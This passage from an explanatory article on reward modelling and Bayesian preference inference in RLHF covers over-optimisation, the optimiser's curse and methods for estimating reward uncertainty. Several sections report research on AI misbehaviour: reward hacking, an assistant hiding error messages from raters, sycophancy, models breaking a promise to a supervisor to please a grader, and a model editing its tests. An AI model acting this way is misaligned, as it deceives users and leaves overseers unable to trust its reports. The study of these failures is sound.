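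r(answer) = τ × log(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the assistant directly. If τ is 1 and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implied reward gap between them is log 4, and the formula gives a 0.8 probability that people prefer the first. DPO therefore also keeps a single best-fitting reward function, stored in the assistant's probabilities.

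### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors overestimates. Suppose all the answers to a request are equally good, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The top score is then too high by an average of about 1.5 among 10 answers, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000.

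Real differences between the options weaken the effect but don't remove it. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate gets the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original article gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Their remedy is to choose the answer with the highest posterior mean. Suppose the true values of the 1,000 answers vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is as large as before. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so each answer's posterior mean is half its score. The top score averages 4.6, so its posterior mean averages 2.3, which is also the average true value of the chosen answer. A posterior mean is the average true value given all the data, and the choice depends only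 on those data, so choosing adds no bias. Aouad and colleagues derive the same equality between average posterior mean and average true value for any assistant that optimises posterior-mean rewards.

Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but some real scores are noisier than others. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25, and a more unusual answer scores 2 with a noise variance of 1. Their posterior means are 1.2 and 1, so the first answer is the better choice. A single reward function ranks the second higher because it outputs only a score, without a measure of how reliable that score is.

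Posterior means give this protection only if the prior and the noise model are correct. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction, objected that they did not know which prior to use. A wrong prior can make the correction too small or too large.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

The optimiser's curse predicts that the chosen answers will be worse than their scores suggest. Experiments also show a worse problem, over-optimisation, in which the true quality of the answers falls while their scores keep rising.

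Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this first in detail. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which Gao and colleagues used to fit smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true reward followed these curves:

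best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a ÷ 2b, with a reward of a² ÷ 4b. Halving b doubles both the best reward and the distance at which it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

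Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model may keep giving higher scores as answers become far too long. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra unit of score still brings a fixed fraction of a unit of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall.

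Over-optimisation also affects newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports experiments in which a judge scores each answer against a list of criteria. In a medical task, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and had declined by step 600, while the training score on the same questions climbed to 72%. In a science task, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

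More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and fitted smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

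Developers can also collect new comparisons on the assistant's latest answers and refit the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final reward, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where refitting slowed over-optimisation but the gains shrank with each round.

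In most of these experiments, the "true" score also comes from a model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading language models, which must all agree that an answer meets a criterion. The paper describes the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge, but not as the truth. Such tests can show that an assistant has exploited a particular judge, but they miss any mistake that the judge and the reference share.

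### Why a low error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. A model can pass this test and still produce a bad assistant. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an invented quotation, which makes the answer worthless but raises its score by 10, enough to beat any honest answer. The average error in the scores is only 0.001. But if the assistant generates 10,000 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, 63% of the answers it keeps will contain an invented quotation. To reduce this to 1%, invented quotations would have to appear in only one generated answer in a million.

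Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low reward-model error on the test data guarantees good behaviour. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which optimising the reward model can still lead to very bad behaviour. The safe level of error depends on how rarely the data include the answers that optimisation will find. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model does not remove the problem in general.

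Experiments also show that a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works in training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy matters most among the best answers, since optimisation concentrates on them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed tests but usually produced worse assistants in training. Some half-trained judges also worked better than fully trained ones.

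All these errors come from limited data and from keeping only one reward function when many fit the data. A system could be more cautious about strange answers if it kept even a rough posterior, for instance by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. Two other errors would remain even if developers had unlimited comparisons and fitted them perfectly.

### Counting votes where stakes differ

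Reward models are usually trained on comparisons pooled from many people, with no record of who made each comparison or why. Suppose someone asks for a biscuit recipe, and the assistant can add a warning about nuts. For 90% of people, the answer without the warning is better by 1 unit because it is shorter. The other 10% have a nut allergy, and for them the answer with the warning is better by 100 units. On average, the answer with the warning is better by 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 units.

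If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, people without an allergy prefer the short answer 73% of the time, and people with an allergy practically never do. The short answer therefore wins 0.9 × 0.73, or 66%, of all comparisons. The pooled reward model scores it 0.65 higher than the answer with the warning, so the assistant learns to leave the warning out.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls information such as the allergy "hidden context". It proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. Once someone is almost certain to choose an answer, caring about it more adds almost nothing to its count. In the paper's example of advice for students, a low-income minority cares a great deal about Pell Grants, a form of US financial aid, but the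 reward model gives their interest too little weight.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If the warning were worth 5 units to people with allergies instead of 100, the short answer would be better on average, but its share of wins would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If people always chose the answer they preferred, the two cases would produce identical data. Recording who made each comparison would reveal that there are two groups, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh one person's needs against another's. Developers who fit a pooled reward model are counting votes, whether or not they intended to. One could defend this on the grounds that nobody can measure stakes fairly.

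In a position paper, *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changes in its inputs, and remain computationally feasible. They call this the "alignment trilemma". For a global population, they say, achieving the first two takes a number of operations that grows as 2 to the power of the number of context dimensions.

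The paper claims to prove this, but it contains only definitions and an informal statement of the result. Its limitations section acknowledges that the bounds are sketches based on worst-case reasoning and that there are no experiments. The definitions also do not obviously imply that the resources needed grow exponentially. A system counts as representative if it estimates, to within ε, how much people value its behaviour on average. If each person's rating lies between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,500 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. That is far fewer than the 10 to 100 million samples that Sahoo and colleagues say true global representation needs.

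That calculation only checks one given system. Finding a system that passes could still be intractable, as it is for many problems in earlier sections. Showing this would require a reduction from a known hard problem, which the paper does not give. The paper's observation that developers often rely on small, similar groups of raters does not depend on the theorem.

### Rewarding what looks good

The other error that unlimited data cannot remove arises when raters see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log of its work. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

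Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The rater assumes that 10% of logs without error messages conceal a failure, so rates such a log 0.9. An assistant that leaves its errors visible averages 0.45, because it gets 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, while one that always hides them gets 0.9 every time. The true average is 0.5 for both, or somewhat less for the assistant that hides errors, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. If the reward model is fitted as though the ratings were based on what actually happened, training on it will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

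RLHF can therefore be expected to favor whatever makes a good impression on the rater. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF produces assistants that make their results look better than they are, spend effort on impressing the rater, or both. A rater who knew that this assistant always hides its errors would value its logs at 0.5, and the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. Developers could also model the rater's beliefs, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes. But even with a correct model of those beliefs, several reward functions sometimes fit the ratings equally well, because two outcomes that always look the same to raters get the same ratings.

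### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy means agreeing with what a user says even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a bias among raters could cause it. They assume unlimited comparisons and a perfectly fitted reward model, so any remaining bias must come from the raters.

For a given request, they take every pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers get higher scores on average exactly when this average is positive. It can be negative even if raters prefer agreement most of the time. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction.

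Training then amplifies the bias. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 unit more than every correcting one. With τ at 1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by e, which raises the rate to 54%. With τ at 0.5, which lets the assistant move further from the original model, the rate rises to 76%. Subtracting 1 from the score of every agreeing answer would return the rate to 30%, but this requires a program to reliably detect agreement with false claims.

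To test this account, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n sampling chose agreeing answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Optimisation can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

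The experiment shows that biased scores lead to sycophancy, but not why the scores are biased. Real reward models learn from limited data, so some may give high scores to a supportive tone rather than to quality, which better fitting could correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias could instead come from raters, who may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user or may share the user's mistake. If raters share the user's mistake, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, but the researchers have not tested this prediction.

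Raters who can't check the facts may also reward the answer that sounds right, as with the hidden error messages. Pooling comparisons could contribute too, if most people mildly prefer reassurance while a few urgently need correction. These explanations call for different remedies, such as better-informed raters for the first and a different way of combining judgements for the second. An assistant may also agree too readily because it updates its beliefs badly during a conversation, which has nothing to do with the reward model.

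### Learning to please the grader

An assistant might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

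They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

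| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the models an incentive to falsify a report. They also tested harmless choices of programming style across 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

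Errors in a reward model fitted to human comparisons do not fully explain why a model would try to please its grader. The grader in these documents is an automatic program that checks code. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause, because working out what the grader rewards earns a high reward in almost any task. This could happen even with a perfect grader, since a model that aims to help and one that aims to please would earn the same rewards. Flaws in the grader add to the problem by giving higher rewards to the model that aims to please. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked its code. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

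Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions of o3 had simply absorbed the documents better, or had more chances to recall them because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither accounts for the increase. But the increase was weaker and less consistent in two of the four main sets of programming tasks, and the evidence about how the tendency grows comes from a single training run. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure.

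## Approximating a distribution over reward functions

A posterior over reward functions would show how much evidence supports a score, which a reward model's score alone does not. Researchers approximate that posterior by drawing samples from it, fitting a Gaussian at its peak, fitting a simpler distribution to it, or training several reward models and comparing their scores.

### Sampling the last layer

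PolicyWalk, the sampler that moves step by step among reward functions, is an example of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The basic version of MCMC repeats three steps:

1. It makes a small random change to the current weights.
2. It divides the posterior probability of the new weights by that of the old ones. The sum over every possible θ, which makes Bayes' rule intractable, is the same for both and cancels out.
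3. If the result is above 1, it moves to the new weights. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the result, and stays where it is the rest of the time.

*Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2021) explains that the error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. Taking a hundred times as many draws therefore cuts the error to a tenth.

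In Bayesian IRL, the second step can require solving a new planning problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this by learning from rankings of recorded Atari games, because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the total reward of each recording. They trained a network to describe each moment of a game with 64 numbers, then froze it and sampled only the last layer, the 64 weights that turn those numbers into a reward. From 12 ranked recordings, a laptop drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one reward function.

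Programs trained on the average of the sampled reward functions outscored the best recording in all five games. In three games they also outscored programs trained on the single most probable sample, for example by 488 to 135 in the racing game Enduro. But an earlier method that fits only one reward function and freezes no layers scored even higher in two of those three games, so averaging may not explain the gains.

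Freezing the lower layers hides some of the uncertainty. If the 64 numbers describing a recipe did not encode whether it contained nuts, none of the 100,000 reward functions could take nuts into account, and their agreement would look like certainty. Drawing more samples would not reveal this omission. Sampling the lower layers too might, but the whole network would then have to reprocess every recording for each proposed change.

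A sampler is also more likely to get stuck when it samples a whole network. With the lower layers frozen and a bell-shaped prior, the posterior has a single peak, but a full network's posterior can have many. Suppose a cook's refusal of meat fits two explanations equally well, concern for animals and concern for health, and the reward functions between them have a total probability of one in a billion. A chain of small steps would have to pass through that region to get from one explanation to the other. In 100,000 steps it almost certainly wouldn't, and its samples would make the explanation it started near look practically certain. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal the problem if they end up at different peaks. A long enough chain would eventually cross, but the time this takes is inversely proportional to the probability of the region between the peaks.

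### A bell curve at the peak

The Laplace approximation is much older than computers. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it in 1774 to estimate the proportion of white tickets in an urn, according to Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022), in *Computing Bayes*. It finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves there, and substitutes a normal distribution with the same curvature:

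variance = −1 ÷ (second derivative of the log posterior at the peak)

Raters preferred the soup recipe to a sandwich recipe in 8 comparisons out of 10. If every reward gap was equally likely beforehand, the log posterior peaks at a gap of 1.39, where its second derivative is −10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −1.6. The approximation's variance is therefore 0.625, which gives the 95% range of −0.2 to 2.9 from the previous section. The exact posterior is lopsided, so the approximation understates the chance of a strong preference for the soup. It gives a 2.5% probability that the gap lies above this range, when the exact figure is 7%. It also gives a 4% probability that people really prefer the sandwich, when the exact figure is 2%. The error shrinks as raters make more comparisons, but extra computation does not reduce it.

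A network has a second derivative for every pair of weights, which comes to half a trillion numbers for a million weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, therefore applied the method only to adapters, small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen language model. They subtracted a multiple of the variance from each score:

cautious score = score − k × variance

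Yang and colleagues tested this by generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 requests and keeping the highest-scoring one. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. With plain scores, the true quality of the chosen answers eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, and the cautious score reduced this over-optimisation. In one example from after long training, the plain reward model gave 7.1 to an answer that kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality", while the larger model gave it −0.9.

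### How a variational approximation becomes too sure

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. The usual choice treats every weight as independent and normally distributed, so a million weights need only two million numbers, a mean and a variance for each. The program adjusts these numbers to minimise the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior. This measure heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but hardly penalises missing regions where it has plenty. The approximation therefore tends to be too narrow and often covers only one of the posterior's peaks.

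The size of the error is easy to derive for two weights. Suppose each has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ. If the approximation has the right means and gives the weights variances s₁ and s₂, then

2 × KL = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²) − log s₁ − log s₂ + a constant

At the minimum, the slope with respect to s₁ is zero, so 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) = 1 ÷ s₁, which gives

s₁ = 1 − ρ²

The same holds for s₂. The approximation keeps only a fraction 1 − ρ² of each weight's variance, leaving the variance that weight would have if the other were known exactly. At a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9, that fraction is 19%.

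The damage is greatest when the assistant has to weigh one want against another. Suppose a cook has always chosen dishes that are both cheap and quick. The assistant can tell that cheapness and speed together matter a lot, but not how much each matters. If cheapness matters more, speed probably matters less, so the importance of one is negatively correlated with the importance of the other, say at −0.9.

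| Quantity | Exact variance | Variational variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on cheapness | 1 | 0.19 |
| Weight on speed | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the two | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Difference between them | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The assistant is less sure than it should be about the sum of the two weights, which the cook's choices have largely settled, and too sure about their difference, where its variance is a tenth of what it should be. Suppose it must buy ingredients for either a cheap, slow stew or an expensive, quick steak. If the average weight on cheapness is 1 unit higher than the average weight on speed, the exact probability that the cook would prefer the stew is 0.70, but the approximation gives 0.95. If the right help is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.1, the assistant should ask, but it will buy the stew ingredients without asking.

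Running the program longer won't correct this, because 0.19 is already the best value the family allows. Martin and colleagues call such methods "intrinsically approximate". A family that includes correlations would remove the error in this example, but it needs about as many numbers as the full Laplace approximation.

Variational methods are still attractive for large models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) use amortised inference, which trains a network to output the approximation directly. They report substantially less over-optimisation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a variational reward model that infers a posterior from a few demonstrations.

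### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, usually on the same comparisons but with different random starting weights. Disagreement among them is a rough measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five at a time and tried three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A larger reward model again stood in for the human raters.

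When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

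Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used real human comparisons. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original model. It preferred the chosen summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did.

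All members of an ensemble shared some errors. In one set of training comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation produces answers so unlike the training data that all the reward models misjudge them in the same way.

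A simple calculation shows why adding members doesn't solve this. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of c, the error of the average of K members has a variance of

c + (1 − c) ÷ K

With c at 0.5, this is 0.6 for five members and never falls below 0.5. The spread among the members reflects only the errors they don't share, so an ensemble is overconfident wherever its members make the same mistake. More computation helps if developers use it to make the members differ, for example by pretraining each one separately, but separate pretraining takes a lot of computation. Attaching several last layers to one shared network takes less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three such layers worked about as well as three separate reward models.

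*RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Laplace approximation of the last layer, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best throughout. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept most of the network frozen benefited greatly from starting with a model that had already learned from about 26 million comparisons. In the two models examined most closely, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates was below 10 percentage points for every method. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. The researchers tested the reward models only on fixed comparisons and did not train an assistant against any of them.

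Two other papers from 2026 did use uncertainty during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable scores less influence when training a language model, and reports less reward hacking than standard training. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with other methods, though the tests used simulated decision and control tasks, not language models.

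### Whether closer to the exact posterior is better

All these methods rely on the assumption that a better approximation of the posterior would give better results. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using small networks that classify images and film reviews. They ran an accurate but very slow form of MCMC on 512 specialised processors. For one set of images, this took the equivalent of more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

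On familiar kinds of images, the near-exact posterior was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the near-exact ones than standard variational inference's were. But when the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur or other distortions, the near-exact posterior did worst of all the methods. Under heavy corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. On the most heavily pixelated images, the near-exact posterior was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

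*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), explains how this can happen. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corners of every image are black, so their pixel values are zero. The weights attached to those pixels have no effect on the network's predictions, so the data provide no evidence about these weights and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise then brightens the corners, each sampled network's predictions change in a different, random way, and averaging the predictions doesn't cancel out the changes. Ordinary training pushes the unused weights to zero, so the resulting network ignores the corners.

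The failure comes from the prior, which treats each unused weight as an independent random number, although nobody expects the brightness of an image's corner to affect which digit it shows. Priors that keep these weights small made the networks more robust. Izmailov and colleagues point out that this is not misspecification in the usual sense, because the networks could represent a good solution and ordinary training found one.

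An exact posterior inherits any errors in its assumptions. It matches a bad prior where there is no evidence, and it concentrates on a wrong answer where there is plenty of evidence but the likelihood is wrong, as with the cook who takes out bread whatever is for lunch. An approximation that takes less compute can do better if its error happens to offset the fault in the model. So a more exact posterior is worth pursuing only if the prior and the model of people are sound.

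Even the near-exact samples may not have covered the whole posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that the separate chains from the first study differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some kinds of corruption, which suggests that each chain explored a different region. This difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap on pixelated images. The experiments did not involve reward models, which might behave differently.

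### What caution buys and costs

Ideal preference inference does not penalise uncertainty, because choosing the option with the highest posterior mean reward gives the best expected result if the posterior is correct. Subtracting a penalty for variance protects against a posterior that is wrong.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how much to subtract. They imagine an opponent who can replace the posterior with a less favourable distribution, but must pay τ times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting reward is

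cautious reward = −τ × log(average of exp(−r ÷ τ))

This formula approaches the mean reward as τ grows and the lowest reward any ensemble member gives as τ approaches zero. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are therefore versions of this formula.

The normal version can be too cautious for a real ensemble. Suppose eight reward models score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, so the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With τ at 0.25, the full formula gives −1.6, but the normal version gives −3.9, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. With five members, the typical error is about 71%, and reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. If the approximation understates the variance, the penalty is too small, and in the stew example it would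 be a tenth of what it should be.

Brown and colleagues show both the benefit and the cost of caution in their Atari experiments. For several ways of playing, they calculated the average total reward across the sampled reward functions and the 5th percentile, which 95% of the samples exceed.

| Game and way of playing | Average | 5th percentile | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider, partly trained program | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
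| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained program | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, program trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, choosing by the average would mean doing nothing, probably because many of the sampled reward functions give a little reward for every moment the game lasts, and a game in which the player does nothing lasts until the emulator stops it. The 5th percentile reveals this mistake. In Breakout, the average picks out the best program, which scores 401, while the 5th percentile favours one that scores 41 and ranks even doing nothing above the best program. None of the 12 recordings scored more than 32, so they could not rule out that the player should hit only the lowest bricks. An assistant this cautious would avoid disastrous meals, but also excellent ones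 unlike anything the cook had made before.

Drawing more samples would not have changed this, because the uncertainty came from the recordings. Brown and colleagues instead added two more recordings. They ranked a game played by the best program above the original 12 and a game in which the player did nothing below them. The 5th percentile then rose from −370 to 289 for the best program and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing.

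## Language models inferring a user's preferences in conversation

A user who asks a chatbot what to have for lunch has usually said little about their tastes. The large language model behind the chatbot computes probabilities for the next word from the conversation. It has no list of possible preferences with a probability for each, but its reply depends on what the user has revealed, so it is making some kind of inference, and researchers can compare the result with exact inference.

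### Inference learned from other users

Suppose a network reads many conversations, each with a different user, and learns to predict what each user will choose next. It never sees θ. If training minimises the same logarithmic loss that developers use for reward models, the best possible prediction is

P(next choice | conversation) = Σ P(θ | conversation) × P(next choice | θ)

The mix of users in the training data acts as the prior. A network that predicted perfectly would therefore behave as if it had computed the posterior, while doing roughly the same amount of computation for every word. This is called amortised inference, and psychologists also use the idea to explain how people learn to infer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained for such inference can come close to the exact answer. A chatbot learns from general text and ratings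 of its replies, so it is not guaranteed to do as well.

Training mostly corrects frequent mistakes. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a traveller who likes long flights, and the network gives that traveller's next choice a probability of 0.5 when the exact figure is 0.9. Fixing the mistake would lower the average loss by only 0.00004. The network should therefore be most accurate with typical users, and its answers about unusual ones should lean towards whatever was common in training. A few choices by the user should correct the answers if the only fault is a prior that suits other people, but if the network never learned to use such evidence, its answers will stay wrong however many choices the user makes.

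### Choosing flights for a stranger

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a flight-booking task adapted from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022). A simulated user has a strong or weak preference in either direction, or no preference, about each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. These five options per feature give 5⁴ − 1 = 624 kinds of user, excluding the one with no preferences at all. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

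*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) compares language models with a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights. Exact inference is easy for this assistant because it considers only 624 hypotheses about the user's preferences. It starts by treating them as equally likely, discards any that conflict with the user's choices, and recommends the best flight under the average of the rest. After five rounds, it was right 81% of the time. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 was right 37% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 Mini and several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also fell far short of the Bayesian assistant, and most improved little after the first round. People who played the assistant improved over the rounds but also fell well short of the Bayesian assistant.

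The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations in which the Bayesian assistant made the recommendations, including its mistakes, a method they call Bayesian teaching. They trained other copies of these models on an assistant that always knew what the user would choose. The table gives final-round accuracy as estimated in the researchers' statistical analysis. None of these models had trained on hotels or shopping.

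| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The shopping task used real products with written descriptions, and users' possible preferences are too varied for anyone to build an exact Bayesian assistant. The advantage of training on Bayesian answers was less consistent there, since Qwen 2.5 did about as well with the other kind of training.

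A model learns more from a Bayesian assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers, probably because the user's first choice depends on tastes not yet revealed in the conversation, while the assistant's first guess depends only on what is in the conversation. Copying the guess therefore teaches the model a rule it can follow. Random mistakes do not help in the same way. When the researchers made 40% of the correct answers wrong at random, the trained model barely beat the original.

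Gemma started poorly because its original training had not taught it the inference, not because it lacked computing power. After Bayesian teaching, the same network did far better with the same amount of computation per word. Gemma also had trouble using preferences once it had them. Its recommendations hardly improved when the researchers described the Bayesian assistant's posterior to it in words, and a simple program that chose flights using Gemma's own stated beliefs did better than Gemma.

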